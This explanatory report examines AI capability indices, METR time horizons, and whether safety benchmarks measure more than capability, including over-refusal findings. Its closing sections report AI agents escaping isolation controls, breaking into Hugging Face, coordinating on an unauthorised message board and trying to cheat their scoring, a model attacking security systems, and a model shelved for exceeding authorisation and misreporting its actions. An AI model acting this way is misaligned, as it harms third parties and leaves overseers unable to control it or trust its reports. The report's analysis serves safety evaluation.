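The most recent claim of an acceleration concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks there in 2026 with access to internal data, and measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

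The choice of models again makes a large difference. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released.

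In Epoch AI's public table, Anthropic's scores rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, they rose by about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. Yet the highest score from any developer rose at nearly the same pace before and after GPT-5, by 14.8 and then 14.9 points a year. Sonnet 4.5 was 3 points behind GPT-5, while Fable 5 set the record. These rates are crude because each is calculated from only two models, but they suggest that some of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up.

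Catching up can't explain the unreleased models if they are well ahead of everyone else's. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that somebody looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress. He thinks the unreleased models rule that reading out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

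Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Infobae, METR also warns that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline inflates the ratio. For example, growth of 20 points a year is twice a baseline of 10 but only about 1.5 times a baseline of 13.

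Such estimates matter because companies tie commitments to them. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

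### Measuring progress in hours

A gain of 14 ECI points a year means little to most people, but METR's time horizon uses more familiar units, minutes and hours. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it will fail at some shorter tasks and succeed at some longer ones.

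Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers describe the trend by how long the horizon takes to double. METR (2026) published a table in January 2026 with three doubling times, which differ only in which models they include. A doubling time of T days means growth by a factor of 2^(365/T) a year. The last column extends each trend for two years from the 320 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5:

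| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× | 1,600 hours |

The forecasts range from less than two working weeks to about forty working weeks. For models since 2023, METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, which contains neither of the other two estimates. A later start date gives more weight to recent progress, which is sensible if the pace has changed, but it also leaves fewer models, so one unusual release matters more. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also warns that METR may skip some releases because of limited capacity, which would reduce the number of recent models further.

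The tasks affect the trend too. In January METR replaced its set of 170 tasks with one of 228. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 57% and 35%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower scores for old models and higher ones for new models make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. (It also corrected a modelling error soon afterwards, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.)

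Analysts also disagree about how much this trend has accelerated. Ho and colleagues cite a fall in the doubling time from seven months to four during 2024, a 75% increase in pace. Epoch AI fitted a trend line with a single bend and found a 40% increase in pace starting in October 2024.

### A measure at its ceiling

To locate a model's 50% horizon well, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. The January set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

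METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Beyond 16 hours, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the fitted curve and a few runs.

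The estimate then becomes very sensitive to scoring choices. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one scores the runs in which the model cheated, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That is more than four and a half doublings, which would take over a year even at the fastest rate in the table above. Sol's results can't show whether the trend has sped up or slowed down, because the choice of scoring rule alone could produce either result.

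The ECI is less vulnerable to this problem because it combines many tests. Sol's ECI is 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. But the index will eventually have the same problem if developers stop adding harder benchmarks.

### Converting points into hours

Ho and colleagues offer a formula for converting their capability score C into a time horizon:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

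They fitted it to about 60% of the models that had both measures and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. That sounds impressive, but both measures rise with time, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated. The formula does less well for some individual models. These are its results next to METR's old and new estimates:

| Model | C | Formula | METR, old tasks | METR, new tasks |
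|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 min | 5 min | 4 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 min | 86 min | 101 min |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 min | 94 min | 121 min |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 min | 138 min | 214 min |

The formula estimates Claude Opus 4's horizon at no more than half the measured value. An underestimate is expected, because Claude models tend to be better at software than their general scores suggest.

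The formula also turns a yearly gain in capability into a doubling time. Adding 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6. The doubling time in months is therefore

12 × ln 2 / (3.69 × 0.55) = 4.1

The paper's main text gives "around 5 months", but a footnote gives about 4, which is correct. Five months would require a slope of 0.45 units a year, at the bottom of the paper's interval. The top of the interval, 0.67, gives 3.4 months.

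Small differences in C become large differences in time horizon. The paper forecasts a score of about 4.4 for October 2028 and a time horizon of 17 weeks. Adding three years of growth at 0.55 per year to GPT-5's score gives 4.3, and an appendix puts the forecast at 4.5. Scores of 4.3, 4.4 and 4.5 correspond to about 1,300, 1,900 and 2,800 hours. The 17 weeks seem to come from the highest score and 168-hour weeks. In 40-hour weeks, 2,800 hours is about 70 weeks. No one has compared the two measures at horizons anywhere near this long, so the conversion is little more than a guess.

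### How far a line can be extended

A trend line can summarise past progress and help with short forecasts. Epoch AI's line for reasoning models reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. The interval covers uncertainty about the scores, the slope and the scatter of individual models, but not the possibility that the trend will change.

The line for non-reasoning models illustrates the danger. In mid-December 2024, the top of its 90% interval was 139, but OpenAI's o1, released that week, scored 142.7. Extending the same line to June 2026 gives an expected record of about 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

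A better curve doesn't solve this problem. Epoch AI found that several accelerating curves also fitted well, and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. It judged the curves mainly by their predictions up to six months ahead, when most of them look alike, but they diverge later. One of the curves, the hyperbola, reaches infinite capability on a specific date, so accurate short-term predictions from a curve don't justify trusting its long-term ones.

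Longer forecasts must account for what drives the trend. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms and data would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year (plausible range 0.1 to 0.5). Their formula would then give a doubling time of about seven and a half months instead of four. Progress may be even slower than that, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. On the other hand, METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, progress could speed up further as the models improve. The trend in past scores is consistent with both a slowdown and a speedup, so choosing between them requires evidence about compute budgets and research methods.

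## Whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond capability

Capability indices mostly leave out safety, which developers report separately using benchmarks for things like honesty, bias and the refusal of harmful requests. A more capable model gets more questions right on almost any test, including safety benchmarks, so a higher safety score does not necessarily mean that a company has made its model safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) was the first large study of how much of a safety score reflects capability.

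### Ranking models twice

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same mean and spread. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component, the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models. This component accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores. Mixtral 8x22B got 4.85, and the much smaller Qwen 1.5 0.5B got −7.56.

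The researchers then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with every benchmark arranged so that a higher score means safer. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. They repeated this with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 models with known or estimated compute. These are some of the results:

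| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks that people wrote to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
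| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

For comparison, pairs of capability benchmarks correlated at 67.5% on average. A stricter comparison is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the combined score, which is about 84%, the square root of the 71% above. By either standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA rank models much as an ordinary capability test does. About half the safety benchmarks in the study had high correlations.

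It is hard to tell from a safety benchmark's name whether its scores correlate with capability. AdvGLUE, a robustness test, adds typos and reworded sentences to an older language test. Its correlation with capability was 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the older test, so the alterations hardly changed what the scores measured. Jailbreak tests are also classed as robustness tests, but their correlations with capability were all negative.

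Ren and colleagues suggest one possible pattern but warn against relying on it without measurement. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise wrongdoing, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves, and a model that knows flattery is dishonest can still flatter people.

WMDP's correlation with capability, though negative at −87.5%, is as strong as any in the table. WMDP is a knowledge test with inverted scores, so a developer can't make a model look safer on it just by making the model more capable, but that doesn't mean it measures something other than capability.

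### Safetywashing

Ren and colleagues use *safetywashing* to mean presenting an advance in capability as an advance in safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that its TruthfulQA score has gone up, and sincerely announce that it has made the model more truthful. They also blame the habit of counting anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety work, and the incentive to mention safety in grant applications.

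Ren and colleagues use the bias benchmark BBQ as an example. Some of its questions leave out information needed to answer them, which gives a biased model room to guess. BBQ's creators added questions with enough information only for comparison. Scores on these comparison questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability, against −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind nevertheless presented scores on the comparison questions as a safety result.

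### How the formula changes the answer

Even with the same models and questions, the link to capability can depend on how researchers calculate the score. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its success rate, is a good example. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. A common measure of this is the Brier score, where lower is better. In simplified form, for answers that a model gives with confidence c and gets right with frequency p, it is

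Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the squared calibration error. The second doesn't depend on the model's confidence and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%.

Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is 95% confident and right 85% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, and the second is overconfident by 10 percentage points. But the second has the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.14 compared with 0.24. Across the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU, compared with 20.1% for calibration error. The Brier score is still useful for comparing ways to calibrate a single model, since accuracy then stays about the same.

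Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar problem in R-Judge, a safety benchmark for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). A model taking R-Judge reads 571 records of what agents did, 301 of them unsafe, and labels each one safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines precision, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

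F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answered "unsafe" would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 301/571, or 0.527, giving an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five distinguished safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

Real models can come close to always answering "unsafe". Llama 3.1 8B cleared only 4% of the harmless records and caught nearly all the unsafe ones, while OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97% of the harmless records and caught about 55% of the unsafe ones. Most people would find Llama useless as a monitor, but its F1 works out at about 0.70, almost the same as o3-mini's 0.702. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, separates them much better, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. A program that always answers "unsafe" would get 0.5.

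Whether R-Judge seems to measure capability also depends on the scoring formula. Across 20 models, the correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged harmless.

### What the correlation can't settle

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure safety. Suppose a hospital uses a model to check drug doses, then switches to a more capable one that makes half as many mistakes. Fewer patients come to harm, whether the improvement came from a safety team or from a bigger training run.

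Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents of this kind, but their argument is mainly about research priorities. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post accompanying the paper, recommends that safety researchers concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve and leave the rest to people who are improving capability anyway. This is sensible advice for someone funding research, but a hospital choosing a model should still care about its error rate.

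Greater capability can also increase other risks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which one might judge less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon and GPT-2 couldn't. A model can therefore improve on most safety benchmarks while posing more total risk.

The correlations also depend on which models developers happened to release. Someone replying to the post pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer, and that newer models have probably had more safety work. Safety could therefore rise with capability without being caused by it. And if developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation could turn positive without any change to the questions. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not intrinsic to a benchmark, and thought it made most sense to calculate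 them among models with similar training.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of differences. If ten models scored between 90.0 and 90.9 in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, but a safety technique that added five points would still stand out. The same author accepted that such a benchmark would be less open to safetywashing than its correlation suggests.

A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A benchmark that gave out scores at random would also have a correlation near zero. There has to be other evidence that the scores mean something, such as agreement with other tests of the same thing.

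### Safety benchmarks that disagree

Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks on the same subject rank models similarly. They started with 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, and dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks on the same subject agreed fairly consistently. Safety benchmarks often didn't, and many of the correlations for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative.

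They also ran a check on individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they tried to predict withheld answers in two ways, from one ability shared by both benchmarks and from a separate ability for each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, separate abilities shouldn't help much. The researchers measured the improvement in AUC, which is the probability that a prediction method ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure:

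| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks on the same subject | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks on the same subject | 0.032 |
| An ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark | 0.012 |
| A refusal benchmark and an over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

By this measure, ethics benchmarks correlate with capability benchmarks about as strongly as capability benchmarks correlate with each other. This finding, from a different method and a larger set of models, is consistent with Ren and colleagues' result for ETHICS.

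Bias benchmarks had a further problem, because the race and gender versions of one test agreed better with each other than two tests of gender bias did. The reverse would be expected if the benchmarks measured racial bias and gender bias. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, despite its link to reasoning. Ren and colleagues' split of the questions suggests that much of this link could come from those with enough information to answer, although the two studies may have scored the ambiguous questions differently.

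Greater knowledge can also worsen a model's bias score. In DecodingTrust-Fair, a model must predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as age, education, race and gender, and it loses points if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps and so score worse. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this benchmark track knowledge more closely than they track scores on other bias benchmarks.

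Tests for agents don't agree much better. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm, which tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. These are five of the 18 models that completed all three, with scores from 0 to 1 and higher meaning safer:

| Model | R-Judge (harmless records cleared) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
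|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

A developer who wanted the safest model would choose o3-mini, GPT-4.1 nano or Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the benchmark. All three results could be correct, because the tests measure different skills: spotting danger in a record, ignoring hidden instructions and refusing a harmful job. But Llama's AgentHarm score is hard to interpret, because AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. A small model may therefore owe part of its score to incompetence. On InjecAgent, only 116 of Llama's 300 responses were valid, and its score could range from 0.12 to 0.74 depending on how one counts the rest.

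### Refusing too much and too little

Refusal is the safety measure most clearly separate from capability, but higher scores aren't always better. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to over 5,000 questions in eight safety benchmarks. They used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then looked for fewer underlying factors that could explain those eight abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69%, and three explained 77% and fitted the data well.

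The factors were named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Their correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous, were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refuse harmful requests more often therefore tend to refuse harmless ones more often too, as Desai and colleagues also found.

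An average of the safety scores is misleading because five of the eight benchmarks reward refusing harmful requests, while only OR-Bench-Hard specifically tests for over-refusal. A model that refused everything would score 100% on those five and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, for an average of 83%. A model that made the right choice 80% of the time on all six would rank lower, though it would be far more useful and arguably no less safe.

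The other two factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer tests whether models refuse harmful requests, but it grouped with TruthfulQA instead of HarmBench. The groups also match the scoring methods exactly. All four benchmarks in the refusal group use a language model as the judge, the two in the contextual harm group check for particular strings of text, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of automatic scorer. Given Desai and colleagues' result on scoring formats, some of this structure may come from the scorers. The conflict between the two kinds of refusal test probably doesn't, since a model that refuses more of everything would produce it under any reasonable scoring.

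The study included no capability benchmarks, so it can't show that its three safety factors are independent of capability. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01, but TruthfulQA was closely related to capability in Ren and colleagues' data, so the "truthfulness" factor could largely reflect capability.

### Seven models and eighteen

Some correlations in this field come from very few models and can disappear when more are tested. When Wang and colleagues had tested seven models, those that cleared more harmless records in R-Judge tended to do worse at avoiding harmful tasks in AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The earlier figure would have been easy to explain, for example by supposing that cautious models are suspicious of everything.

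If two rankings are unrelated, Spearman's correlation still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

1 / √(n − 1)

where n is the number of models. That is 0.41 for seven models and 0.24 for 18. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven models at random from their 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. This is about what one would expect from unrelated rankings. They had a similar experience with R-Judge and MMLU, where the correlation for harmless records cleared fell from 0.85 with their first nine models to 0.16 with 20.

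Eighteen models is also a small sample. Leaving out a single developer changed the estimate from +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer, so a moderate relation in either direction is still possible.

The same formula gives 0.20 for Ren and colleagues' 26 models. Correlations of about 80% are far too large to be chance, and so is the −66.8% for sycophancy. But correlations between roughly −40% and 40%, which include most of the bias and jailbreak results, could easily come from benchmarks unrelated to capability. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other and aren't fully independent.

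### Knowledge, refusal and propensity

A higher score on a knowledge test such as ETHICS or TruthfulQA shows that a model recognises more moral considerations or repeats fewer misconceptions. This can be useful, but it is poor evidence that the developer has made any special effort on safety or that the model will act on what it knows. A high score on WMDP is a useful warning, since a model with more dangerous knowledge could do more harm if people got around its safeguards.

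There is a stronger case that refusal scores measure something beyond capability, since models of similar capability can differ a lot in what they refuse. Among the more capable models in Wang and colleagues' largest sample, scores for resisting jailbreaks ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. After adjusting for knowledge, AgentHarm had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate jailbreak test (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97), which is decent evidence that both detect a willingness to help with harmful requests. But a refusal score means little without an over-refusal score, and neither covers what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

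Propensity is the hardest to summarise. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, in areas such as hacking and self-proliferation. Its safety scores correlated at only about 0.10 with models' ratings from Arena users, so the ratings accounted for about 1% of the variation. In Wang and colleagues' study, models made 100 decisions in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak information. Mistral Large did so 85% of the time and o3-mini 1% of the time. Across 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safe behaviour. Adding 19 more models weakened the correlation to −0.16, but the data can't show whether that change was real.

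Capability therefore appears to be a poor guide to propensity, but it is too early to say whether more capable models generally behave better or worse. The sycophancy result is strong for 2024 models, but in their post, Ren and colleagues thought it reasonable to predict that sycophancy, like TruthfulQA, would become more closely tied to capability as models improved.

None of this supports a single safety score, or a claim that one model is 10% safer than another. These studies mostly compare benchmarks with each other, and a benchmark that agrees with others may still fail to predict harm outside the laboratory. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced the ranking of models on each of their three factors quite well with just 25 questions, but they note that this doesn't show the full benchmarks predict safety in real use.

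To show that it has improved safety, a developer could at least hold capability constant, by testing the same model before and after a safety measure or by comparing it with others of similar capability. Ren and colleagues doubt that this practice would last once a benchmark became popular, because raising the score with a more capable model would be easier. They recommend building the control into the benchmark itself. Calibration error does this by leaving out the part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy.

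## Dangers that a general capability score does not show

Safety benchmarks are hard to interpret, and there is a serious argument for using general capability to gauge danger instead. A model can't cause harm that requires skills it lacks. If it can't write a working program, it can't write one that breaks into a bank, whatever its user wants. Skills also tend to rise together, so a model with a low general score probably lacks the dangerous skills too. On this view, the score indicates an upper limit on the harm a model can do.

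Using a general capability score to judge a model's danger assumes that no dangerous skill is far ahead of the score, and that tests reveal all of the model's abilities. These assumptions hardly matter when general-purpose models differ greatly in capability. For example, people do not worry that GPT-2 will attack a power station. But both assumptions are doubtful for models near the frontier.

Even a reliable ceiling wouldn't be enough to predict how much harm to expect below it, because that depends on the model's skill at the particular harmful task, its propensities, its safeguards and who has access to it. In 2026, a general score was misleading or irrelevant in cases involving each of these factors.

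### Skills ahead of the average

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Claude Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the company's version of the ECI, which uses internal test results. On two tests of attacking software, Mythos 5 is far ahead:

| Model | Anthropic's index (95% interval) | Open-source test: found a flaw | Open-source test: top scores | Firefox test: working attacks |
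|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) | 79.4% | 4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) | 80.0% | 13 | 88.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) | 78.7% | 17 | 98.0% |

The ECI formula can roughly convert this gap into index points. Mythos 5's odds of success on the Firefox test are 0.884/0.116, or 7.6, and Opus 5's are 1.1, so the ratio is about 6.9. If the test had the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21, Mythos 5 would be ln(6.9)/0.21, or about 9 points, ahead of Opus 5 in the ability tested, although the general index puts it about 1 point behind.

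An index for cybersecurity alone could miss this too, because the three models find flaws about equally often. They differ mainly in how well they turn flaws into attacks. (The Firefox test uses an old version of the browser with some defences removed, so 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 could break into almost any browser.)

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks time horizons for cybersecurity tasks much as METR does for software, but at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 "substantially exceeded" both trends.

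Record scores on the public ECI kept rising by about 15 points a year. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the horizon would double every four months, so AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months was roughly in line with general progress. Only the two newest models stand out. METR's software trend barely changes, since AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.

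AISI doesn't know whether the two models are the start of a faster trend, and it can't measure how far ahead they are, because its set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and both models nearly always complete them. Some of the change also showed up in a general index. Anthropic's own index jumped with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic now considers a one-time rise.

### Ability that tests miss

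AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable over time, which it says understates what the models can do. In its simulated attacks on company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve with more.

A model can also improve without changing its name. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. Anyone relying on the earlier result would have underestimated the newer version.

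Anthropic found that its models did worse on some biological tests because they refused to help, so it took several of the scores from an earlier version that had not been trained to refuse. A test score therefore often underestimates a model's ability, which weakens the ceiling argument because it assumes that scores are not too low.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, are the same model, with identical weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but its filters block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards in Mythos 5.1, which only vetted people and organisations can use directly.

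On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers any request to Fable 5.1 that the filters flag. Anthropic therefore describes Fable 5.1's performance on cyber tasks as "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company has released. A general index would presumably give Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 almost the same score, because few of its tasks would trigger the filters.

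Mythos 5.1's results overstate the danger of the public product, while Fable 5.1's understate the danger of a stolen copy, which may not have the filters.

Even written instructions can greatly change how often a model gives harmful answers. Anthropic sent harmful requests in seven languages to several models. Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers 94.7% of the time and Opus 5 96.3%. With the instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the figures were 99.5% and 98.5%. The instructions cut Fable 5.1's harmful answers about elevenfold and moved it ahead of Opus 5.

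Safeguards can also fail. Trajectory Labs, an Anthropic contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get working attacks from Fable 5.1 and never got one from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did produce a working attack, but only with help from a second, less capable model. Neither model's capability score would have shown what the two could do together.

Filters also hinder defenders. According to Fortune (2026), when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. They refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model. A safeguard that reduces harm from attackers can therefore increase harm by hindering the response to an attack, and it would be hard to capture both effects in one number.

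### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing several models' cyber abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents were involved. The agents were supposed to work separately but exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting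 harder* (2026). Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole test, and they then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it.

If the cheating had worked, the agents would have received credit for tasks they hadn't done. Their scores would not have measured their willingness to attack another company's systems, which was the more important finding. People can detect this kind of conduct only by reading the records of what agents did.

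A ranking by skill would not have identified the right model either. An internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible for the incident. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cyber ability, one level below "Critical". GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, wasn't involved.

The models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards in its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. Even if so, the conduct itself is no less worrying. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security, and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier.

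### Conduct can improve and then get worse

OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from the same test to see whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. The tests were simulations without the usual cyber safeguards, so 56% isn't a rate for ordinary use. Still, Astra scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index and behaved much better in these tests.

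In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It also gave users less accurate accounts of what it had done than the previous version did. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than that version on two safety evaluations, though the public reports don't identify them.

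Jain also said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Persistence probably raises benchmark scores, because a model that keeps trying finishes more tasks. It might also lead a model to look for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask. If so, the same change in training could both raise a capability index and make the model more dangerous, but OpenAI hasn't said that this happened.

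Anthropic's models don't show a simple relation between capability and conduct either. Mythos 5.1 has a higher index score than Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but in Anthropic's automated tests of conduct it did slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. This fits the weak and unstable correlations between capability and propensity in the benchmark studies.

### Who can use the model

OpenAI released Astra widely but initially limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more people working on defence through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with these functions, which most customers can't use.

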